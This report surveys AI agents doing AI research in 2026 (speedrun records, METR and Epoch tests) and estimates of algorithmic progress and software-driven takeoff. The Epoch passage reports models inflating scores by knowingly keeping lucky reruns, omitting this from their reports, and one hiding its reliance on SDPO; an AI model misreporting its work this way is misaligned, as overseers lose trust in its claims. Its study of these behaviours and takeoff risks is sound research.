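### How much AI agents can find

Between late 2025 and early 2026, AI agents and human partners shared credit for four speedrun records. Each record cut the time by 0.5% to 1.3%, which is typical for the contest, and none involved a deep idea. Dualverse AI's agent system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings for months. An automated system described in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* later cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or about 3%.

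Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, ran a much larger search on another track of the contest. This track counts training steps instead of seconds, and contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents worked for about two weeks, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They made about 10,000 training runs, which took 14,000 H200 chip-hours. The better result reduced the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

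The agents were good at trying many settings and combining known methods, but they did badly when the company required new ideas. In that phase, every proposal had to pass a novelty check, and none of the agents' ideas improved on the starting point. Their final recipes depended on optimizers that human contestants had published during the search. They also made mistakes that a careful researcher would avoid, such as rejecting a new optimizer before adjusting its learning rate. Claude often stopped after reporting that it had run out of options, and in one session it was idle for a total of about 22 hours.

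In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, tried to measure the cost of their work on the timed contest. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that METR ran six agents for up to five days each, with a limit of $10,000 per agent, including the cost of chips. The agents started from the record of 85.56 seconds and could use 32 H100 chips at once. After METR repeated the measurements to remove lucky results, Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, produced no improvement.

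METR compared these gains with human work by calculating an expenditure horizon, the budget below which an agent achieves more than people would for the same money and above which it achieves less. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, so each agent did the equivalent of one or two human contributions. The horizon depends heavily on what human progress costs. If people could gain 1% for $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120. If they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400.

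Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, and METR thought its setup used them inefficiently. Cheaper experiments would not have changed the final gains much, because the agents had mostly stopped finding large improvements. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept, although most amounted to "fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favorite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by examining how long each training step took. One rejected idea was to stop training part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which would not help with any other target.

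Newer models did much better within a few weeks. In August 2026, Prime Intellect published 153 runs with 18 models on the track scored by step count. Each run had eight H200 chips and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than eight days. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, which is 82% of the way to the human record. Claude Opus 5 got 54% of the way and GPT-5.5 got 8%.

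GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps in Prime Intellect's earlier search. It had far more time and computing power then, and it could also read the methods of human contestants. Its poor result without those methods suggests how much it had relied on them. Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day, about half of its total, and another 284 over the next seven and a half days. The company chose the most promising of several runs to continue, so a typical run would do worse.

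Almost all the models found similar ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. They differed in how well they tested their ideas. The weaker models often rejected an idea after a single unlucky run or because of a bug in their own code. The stronger models repeated experiments when results were close and retried failed ideas after changing the training recipe. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together.

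The human record was 1.27 times as efficient as the starting recipe, and Fable 5 reached 1.21 times. Fable 5's gain is less than 0.1 OOMs, so a sprint would need many such gains in different parts of the software to get far. The contest's other tracks allow larger changes. Intology, another AI company, tested agents on one of these tracks in its NanoGPT-Bench, giving them about 2.7 days with eight H100 chips and no internet. Prime Intellect reports that the agents recovered less than 10% of the progress that people had made in five months.

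Anthropic's figures look far larger. The company tests its models on a related task, speeding up the training of a small model on ordinary processors, and publishes the results in the reports that accompany new models. According to Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*, Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* puts Claude's speed-up of training code at about 52 times. As with the matrix program that began in plain Python, the starting code probably explains more of the difference between 52 times and METR's 1.5% than the models do, since nobody had spent two years removing the waste from Anthropic's test program.

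### Tuning a method and inventing one

The speedrun suits AI agents unusually well because a training run takes minutes, the score is one number, and small changes to existing methods can improve it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of agents on a part of research that suits them less well. The agents had to invent a method for post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper.

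Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to carry out the whole project, from first idea to written report. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing methods. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after accounting for the extra time. Even that gain appeared to come from methods the model already had access to. Fable 5 achieved about 2%, effectively no improvement.

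Both models inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the luckiest outcomes, and their working notes show that they knew this would be the effect. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. If researchers have to check every claim an AI makes, they lose much of the time that the AI saves.

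Fable 5 therefore came close to the human record when it could adjust an optimizer but made almost no progress when it needed a new training method. One test with a single target technique is weak evidence for a general limit, and post-training experiments are slower and noisier than speedrun runs. But Prime Intellect found the same weakness on the speedrun itself, where slow experiments cannot explain it. An AI with these abilities could quickly find the savings from better settings and faster code, but would then need people for many of the larger ideas. An AI that matched its designers in every part of research would not have this weakness, so it could do more than the agents of 2026.

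Newer models scored higher on Epoch AI's test, mainly because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it never mentioned in its report. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce SDPO too, but gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper, and none of these attempts matched the human researchers' score. Even when a model knew the idea, it still had to implement it correctly and keep going after failed experiments.

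## Which gains in AI have grown with scale

The speedrun's methods saved about the same share of compute on models twelve times larger, so they behaved much like constant-factor gains. Some of the most important improvements in language models saved little on small training runs and a great deal on large ones. A sprint would benefit less from improvements of that kind, because the number of chips would hardly grow, and neither would the largest possible training run.

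### Shifts and tilts

Researchers usually plot reducible loss against training compute on logarithmic axes. A scaling law is then a straight line that slopes downward, and the scaling exponent is its steepness. A constant-factor gain shifts the line left without changing its slope. If new software needs a tenth of the compute, for example, every point moves left by one power of ten. A better exponent makes the line steeper, so the horizontal distance between the old and new lines, which represents the saving in compute, grows with scale.

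One training run with each method is not enough to distinguish a shift in the scaling curve from a tilt, because both explanations fit two points perfectly. Several runs over a narrow range of compute help only a little. Suppose an old method has a scaling exponent of 0.067 and a new one has an exponent of 0.093. By the break-even formula for scaling laws, the saving from the new method grows 1.3 times when compute doubles, 15 times when it grows a thousandfold, and about 210 times when it grows a millionfold. Doubling compute changes the ratio between the two reducible losses by less than 2%, and a poorly chosen learning rate could hide a difference that small.

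The history of leading models is also hard to interpret because developers trained each generation with both newer methods and more compute. Anyone who compares a 2023 model with a 2017 model sees the combined effect, and has to assume something about the shape of the scaling curve to separate the two.

### How the transformer's advantage grew

For several years, the standard estimate of software progress was a single yearly rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted scaling laws that allowed for progress over time to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 22,000 times over the whole period.

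In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of that gain by experiment. They compared transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which were common before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, while a transformer uses attention to relate each token directly to earlier ones.

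In one set of experiments, researchers replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested improvements made the modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and one further change to the network brought the total to about 76 times. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

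Multiplying many constant-factor gains can overstate their combined effect. Here, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, or 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs), but the combined gain was only 7.9×, or 0.9 OOMs, presumably because some of the improvements remedied the same weakness. The speedrun's totals don't have this problem, since contestants timed each change on top of all the earlier ones.

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. A transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089,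 so the gain from those improvements depended little on scale.

Correcting how developers divided compute between model size and data also produced a gain that grew with scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model. With a hundred times the compute, their formula makes the model about 29 times larger and the training text only 3.5 times longer. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and training text should grow about equally, which here means roughly tenfold each. The two methods perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the older one wastes more and more compute beyond that.

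Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, to estimate how much each change helped by then.

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7 times |
| Other changes | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

Measured in orders of magnitude, the two changes whose gains grow with scale account for 88% of this total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the exponents.

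Small errors in the exponents matter because the largest networks in the experiments were thousands of times smaller than leading models. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485 to about 36,000 times. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. In every case tested, though, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the progress.

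### The rate depends on where one measures it

If efficiency gains grow with scale, the rate of software progress depends on how much compute a developer uses. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer using only 10¹⁶ FLOP might have seen a gain of about 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years. Developers using the most compute saw gains in the thousands.

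Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same comparison for 2017 to 2025, using figures from an earlier version of the study. Efficiency rose about 21,400 times for developers whose compute grew with that of the leading models, but only 155 times for someone who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It therefore doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and every 13 months with fixed compute. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, which can't happen again.

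Measured efficiency gains depend as much on the baseline as on the scale. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this halves the compute needed at any scale. If developers kept training such models with more compute each year and changed nothing else, their efficiency would appear to rise 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice the baseline's relative to an ordinary transformer.

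The study may understate how much of the gain depends on scale. Forethought points to later research in which the saving from a mixture of experts grows with compute. One estimate puts the saving at 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and another puts it at 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. Some other gains shrink with scale. For example, filtering out poor training text helps a small run, but one group of researchers found that with enough compute, not filtering is best.

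### Byrnes's breakdown

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes uses an earlier version of the same experiments to argue that the usual halving times are misleading. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning method, including new network designs and optimizers, have raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

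Byrnes puts other kinds of progress in separate categories because they follow different patterns. Methods that let models handle long documents seemed very important, but Byrnes could not quantify their benefit. Optimizing software for particular hardware might make it 20 times as efficient as a careless first version, or 3 times as efficient as a version with the easy improvements already made, and then the gains stop. Better data clearly helps, and some of it comes from distillation. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers, and it makes long step-by-step reasoning possible. Byrnes does not count either as an efficiency gain because they change what a model can do.

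On this view, the 8-month halving time mostly reflects the transformer's advantage growing with scale. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only made it bigger, Ho and colleagues' method would still have shown software improving every year.

Byrnes also disputes Dario Amodei's guess that efficiency rises about fourfold a year, which seemed to imply a gain of at least 3,000 times over seven years. Byrnes suspects Amodei's estimate includes some gains twice. Suppose a company's utilization drops from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. They have done real work, but the company's output has grown only in proportion to its chips. Multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5 for better software would count that work twice.

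Another common estimate is that efficiency rises threefold a year, as measured by the cost of running a model of a given quality. Byrnes attributes most of that gain to distillation, which requires ever better large models to distill from.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's program for training a small chatbot. By early 2026 it could match GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 1/600 of what GPT-2 cost to train. Byrnes suggests that the saving could break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that a low estimate of algorithmic progress is compatible with a very large fall in cost.

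Byrnes wrote the post quickly, had no experience training language models, and raised the estimate for the core learning method from between 3 and 5 times to 10 after readers objected. Amodei has seen far more of the unpublished evidence. A tenfold gain since 2018 is also less than the speedrun's rate of about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year would give, but both rates are well below the older estimate of 2.8 times a year.

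### What a sprint could expect

The estimates differ a great deal in how long people would take to make software a thousand times more efficient.

| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with compute growing | 2.8 times | 6.6 years |
| Forethought, with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9 times | 11 years |
| Byrnes, core learning methods since 2018 | 1.3 times | 26 years |

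If good ideas didn't become harder to find, AIs would have to do research about 7, 11 or 26 times as fast as people did to make the same progress in one year. A forecaster who applies the 8-month halving time to a sprint therefore assumes gains that people got partly by buying more chips. Byrnes's figure may be too low for this purpose because it leaves out improvements in data and in the use of chips, which could also happen during a sprint.

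A fixed stock of chips leaves some room for larger training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart). A developer could make one run much larger by taking chips from other work. If the run were ten times larger, the compute saved by an improvement that changed the slope of the scaling line as much as the transformer did would grow by another factor of 2.4.

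An AI might also find new ideas whose benefit grows with scale. Between 2012 and 2023, people found two large improvements of this kind. AIs doing research ten times as fast might find one every six or seven months, if more exist. If one of them improved the scaling exponent in the same proportion as the transformer did, and only matched existing methods in tests a million times smaller than the largest run, it would reduce the compute needed at full scale by a factor of about 210, or 2.3 OOMs.

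Gundlach and colleagues point out that such ideas may look modest in small experiments, or even make results worse, so researchers need large runs to discover them. Those runs would compete for the same fixed supply of chips.

Forethought argues that dependence on scale could make a software-driven takeoff either less or more likely. It implies that people made slower progress at fixed compute, so a forecaster who expects the future to resemble the past should expect a slower takeoff. But it also makes the past a less reliable guide. If each level of compute makes new ideas worth using, a takeoff that begins when training runs use 10³² FLOP might have many improvements available that nobody could have found at 10²⁷. On this argument, the most improvements would remain to be found if the takeoff began soon after a large expansion in hardware.

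Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff at Forethought, still considered the matter open in November 2026. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that progress might be much slower if developers couldn't increase the scale of training, but counted METR's claim that it saw "no foreseeable bottlenecks" as evidence against this. Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff from a future kind of AI that will replace language models and need very little compute to train. On this view, the record of language models is weak evidence of how fast the new kind could improve.

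### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which they learn from a large body of text, and before any reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed this measure as a basis for common safety limits.

The record gives each model's log-perplexity, another name for its loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 37% for the correct token. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, or about 47%, and an unreleased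 model from November scored 0.732.

Most of the improvement came recently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The estimate is rough because there are so few models. 机器之心 gives METR's range as about 4 to 10 times.

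Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should therefore fall by a little less each year. A sevenfold acceleration means that OpenAI's effective compute grew faster, the exponent improved, or the measurement is misleading.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists reasons to doubt the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change, and the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubted that it was. A model trained on a larger share of code could also score better on this sample without improving at predicting other text.

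Anthropic's losses also fall faster in 2026, which makes it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artifact. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published them in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, the latter for an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year. This acceleration is much smaller than OpenAI's, though the two companies' losses aren't directly comparable, because loss depends on the text and the tokenizer.

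More compute could explain much of OpenAI's result. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor gw (2026) noted that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's reading, OpenAI fixed its problems in early 2026, applied the accumulated research and then trained on chips it had been unable to use well. If so, the steep fall reflects OpenAI catching up, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate from it.

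Larger training runs probably explain less of Anthropic's progress, since most of its 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan said that software progress had come to account for most of the growth in ability, and that a developer might be able to remain among the leaders without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. That is the best evidence in these records that large gains are possible without larger runs. It doesn't show that such gains are possible with a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic also uses a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

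We also can't tell from how fast the loss fell how much more efficient the software became. For example, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.902 with o3 to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Using the transformer exponent of 0.093, that improvement needed about 6 times the effective compute if the irreducible loss is zero, and about 100 times if it is 0.5. A small tilt would change both figures.

Pretraining loss also doesn't capture all the gains software can produce. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but 机器之心 reports that o1 scores 15 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the original index to April 2024, around the time reasoning models began to appear and when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. The index did not speed up to match the loss in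 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better software. To find out whether newer methods shift the scaling curve or change its slope, a developer would also have to train the methods of 2025 and 2026 at several scales and compare the slopes.

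## How much better the software could become on the same hardware

Past rates of progress don't show how much room for improvement is left. One way to estimate it is to compare AI with the human brain, which reaches human ability on a limited amount of computation. If training an AI of the same ability takes ten thousand times as much computation as the brain uses, better software could in principle cut the computation needed for training by a factor of at least ten thousand.

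Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used this comparison in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (August 2025) to estimate how far software could improve. Some limit must exist, since no program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top human expert. They estimated that when an AI can do all the research at an AI company, its software will still be 6 to 16 OOMs from its effective limits, or a factor of a million to ten quadrillion. Matching the efficiency of human learning accounts for 2 to 6 of these OOMs, and exceeding it accounts for the other 4 to 10.

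### The gap between AI training and human learning

Davidson and Houlden put a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ FLOP. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so this implies the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the rated speed of one leading AI chip of 2023. They assumed that developers would train the first AI able to automate AI research with 10²⁸ FLOP, and that the finished AI would match a human expert when both used the same amount of compute. Its training would then be 10,000 times, or 4 orders of magnitude, less efficient than human learning. They widened this to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude because both figures are very uncertain.

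Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so estimates of the brain's compute depend on how their activity is converted into FLOP. A lower estimate implies more room for AI to improve. Joe Carlsmith, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the synapses between the brain's neurons each second, and that each signal is worth 1 to 100 FLOP. Steven Byrnes preferred the low end of both ranges in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 10²³ FLOP in thirty years. Jacob Cannell put the thirty-year total at 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*.

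The assumption that training the AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP looks high at the end of 2026, when most new Claude models still take less than 10²⁶. If an AI trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP could automate AI research, its training would be only 2 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, which is the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. The takeoff would then start with better software, leaving less room for improvement.

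Six months before this estimate, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimated about 13 OOMs. It assumed a GPT-6 trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, which would continue the pace of growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That put AI 5 OOMs behind human learning, and improvements beyond the brain added 4 to 12 more, for a total of 9 to 17 with a midpoint of 13. The later estimate has a midpoint of 11 because it assumes a smaller training run and a lower maximum for improvements beyond the brain, each of which lowers the midpoint by one OOM. Neither change came from a new measurement of AI or of the brain.

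### Seven ways to learn better than a brain

Davidson and Houlden listed seven reasons to think that software could learn more efficiently than people do.

| Limit on human learning | Possible gain from removing it |
|---|---|
| Too little data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Much of the data is irrelevant | 3 to 10 times |
| Poor quality of the relevant data | 3 to 300 times |
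| Biological constraints on the brain | 3 to 100 times |
| Most brains fall short of the best possible human brain | 3 to 10 times |
| Evolution did not find the best learning rules | 3 to 30 times |
| People coordinate slowly | 3 to 10 times |

Even an expert in machine learning studies relevant material for at most eight hours a day, and spent some of their time at school on poetry and history. The material is rarely as clear as an excellent teacher could make it. An AI could write even better lessons and include demonstrations of superhuman work.

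Biology also restricts how the brain can learn. Signals travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts based only on nearby activity, whereas a training program can adjust every weight according to the whole network's error. A transformer can also use the same weights in many places, which a brain cannot. On the other hand, evolution shaped the brain's hardware and learning method together, while a software sprint has to use chips that people designed for something else. AI chips also have constraints, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory.

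The estimate for human variation comes from imagining a person with all the best genetic variants, who might score more than 100 IQ points higher than people do now. The estimate for better learning rules rests on the limits of evolution, which searches blindly and sometimes gets stuck with a poor design, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end near where it began. Evolution also had to fit the brain's instructions into a genome of about a billion bits, whereas an AI could write a far more complicated learning method. Copies of an AI might also work together by sharing their internal states directly, instead of putting their thoughts into words as people have to.

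Chess is evidence that a system designed for one task can need far less computation than a brain. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who observed that a program can beat any human player using much less computation than an insect's brain. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, would do far better at science than people. Nobody knows whether specialized design could save as much computation in research as it does in chess.

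### Why the maximum is 10 and not 14

The seven low figures multiply to about 7,300, or 3.9 OOMs, and the high figures to about 9 × 10¹³, or 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the maximum to 10 OOMs. They had originally put the high total at 12. When a LessWrong reader pointed out that it was 14, Davidson corrected the total but left the maximum at 10. The maximum is therefore a judgment about what is plausible rather than the product of the seven estimates.

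Double counting seems likely. Irrelevant lessons and poor lessons are partly the same problem, and a person with an unusually good brain may already have some of the better learning rules. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements in their transformer experiments, the total gain was about a third fewer OOMs than multiplying the separate gains would predict. If the same share were lost here, the high total would fall from 14 OOMs to 9.4, close to the maximum Davidson and Houlden chose. The low total would also fall, from 3.9 to 2.6, but they left that end of the range unchanged.

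The seven gains are also unlikely to all be near their maximum or all near their minimum. If the errors in the seven guesses are independent, the total most likely lies between about 6.5 and 11.4 OOMs. But the errors may not be independent, because someone who is too optimistic about one way of beating the brain may be too optimistic about the rest.

Davidson and Houlden thought that better learning rules might give a gain of 3 to 30 times. One LessWrong critic asked why the gain could not be 300 or 3 million times, since the known laws of physics hardly restrict it. The critic also saw no argument for the size of most of the other ranges, and worried that readers would mistake a formal model for evidence.

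Davidson accepted much of this. The figure for learning rules was meant to cover all the improvements nobody had thought of, and Davidson called it especially ungrounded. Davidson had asked various people how software could surpass the brain and by how much, and then had others review the answers. Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the published range, which would make very large takeoffs more likely. Davidson also thought a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate considerably.

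But Davidson argued that the estimate did contain some evidence, because the interviews turned up several important ways to improve on the brain when they could have turned up none. Readers can also check the reasoning behind some of the figures, such as those for too little data and irrelevant data. These points reasonably support the claim that there is substantial room to improve on the brain. They give little support to any particular maximum, because a list of known improvements can't show how large the unknown ones are.

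### Does the brain have too little data?

The largest gain in the table, up to 5 of the 14 OOMs, comes from applying DeepMind's Chinchilla results to the brain. A rule of thumb based on those results is that a language model should train on about 20 tokens per weight. Davidson and Houlden treated each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as a weight and each second of thirty years as one data point, for a total of 10⁹ data points. Under the rule, 10¹⁴ weights would need 2 × 10¹⁵ data points, about two million times as many.

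A network that is too large for its data wastes compute, because every data point passes through all the weights. A much smaller network could reach the same loss by training on somewhat more data. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher who has studied scaling laws, calculated that training the smaller network would take 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute than the brain uses.

DeepMind's published formula shows where the saving comes from. For a model with N weights and D tokens of data, the reducible loss is about

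406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

With the brain's numbers, the part of the loss that depends on size is only 0.007, while the part that depends on data is 1.24, so extra synapses barely reduce the loss. Reaching the same total with the least compute takes about 250 million weights and 8 billion data points. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with 6 × 10²³ for a network the size of the brain. The difference is about 4.7 OOMs, close to Besiroglu's result.

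Taken literally, this implies that a human lifetime of learning amounts to only one and a half times the computation of the original run in the NanoGPT speedrun, which took 45 minutes on eight chips and used about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at 40% utilization. A model with 250 million weights is only twice the size of the one in that contest, and no model of that size comes anywhere near human ability. The brain must get far more out of a second of experience than a transformer gets out of a token, and a formula fitted to transformers can't show how much more the brain would gain from extra data.

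Davidson and Houlden acknowledged that the brain might follow a completely different scaling rule. They still found it very plausible that the brain has too little data, since no animal can spend thousands of years learning.

The result also depends on what counts as a data point. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell divides a lifetime into about 10 billion moments, each with its own image, and estimates that they contain about 10¹⁵ bits in total. The brain's synapses can store about the same amount, which Cannell thinks is probably no coincidence. DeepMind's formula still gives a saving of almost 4 OOMs if we count ten data points a second instead of one, but most of the saving disappears if we count bits.

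Cannell also points out that a large network trained on little data ends up with different abilities from a small one trained on a lot. GPT-4 may have trained on the equivalent of a thousand human lifetimes of text. It had far more knowledge than any one person but still seemed to lack much of an expert's ability to reason about new problems. The brain's combination of a large network and little data may therefore be good for some purposes, even though it would be poor for predicting text.

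To achieve this gain, an AI project would need both a learning method as good as the brain's and a much larger amount of suitable data than any person sees. At 20 tokens per weight, a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 180 trillion tokens. The three gains related to data make up 8.5 of the 14 orders of magnitude, so a large part of the estimated room for improvement depends on where such data would come from.

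Better data has helped before. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress came from data, though he relies on experience rather than detailed evidence. Davidson told a reader that not thinking carefully about data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. During a sprint, AI systems would have to produce their own training material, and they probably wouldn't find another source as convenient as the internet. But the internet is poorly suited to teaching real-world tasks, so they might do much better by writing material aimed at the skills they lack.

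### More ability or less compute

One reason Davidson and Houlden gave for doubting their estimate is that it far exceeds any efficiency gain on record. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it did not find much larger gains over any period.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because Epoch AI measured how much less compute developers needed to reach a fixed level of ability, while the 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain describe how much more ability software could produce from a fixed amount of compute. There is probably more room for the second kind of improvement. If training a human-level expert took 10 OOMs less compute than a human lifetime of learning, it would take 10¹⁴ FLOP, or a tenth of a second on one leading chip. That is enough to train a model with 100 million weights on about 170,000 tokens, roughly the length of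 a long novel. Nobody could learn a profession from that little text, however good the learning method. But no similar argument limits how much a mind could learn from 10²⁴ FLOP of perfectly organized study.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the boldest claim about how little hardware a human-level mind needs. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky's view that a superintelligence could probably run such a mind at human speed on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. Byrnes thought this unlikely because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which is probably too little to hold what a person knows. The chip also seems too slow to process video in real time.

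Davidson agreed that the difference weakened the argument from history and knew of no data on gains in ability at fixed compute. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues come close to providing such data. For notable models in 2023, they found a total gain of 3.5 OOMs over eleven years, compared with less than 1 OOM at small scale, so gains seem larger when developers use new methods to reach higher ability. That total is still well below the 6 OOMs at the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range.

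Recent estimates of the yearly fall in training compute needed for a given capability are much higher than Epoch AI's. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, gives a factor of about 60 a year under one analysis of the data and 16 under another. It forecasts a factor of 20 for the next year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200. At 16 times a year, the compute needed would fall by 3.6 OOMs in three years. But developers who are catching up can train on text written by stronger models, and the most capable AI in the world would have no stronger model to learn from.

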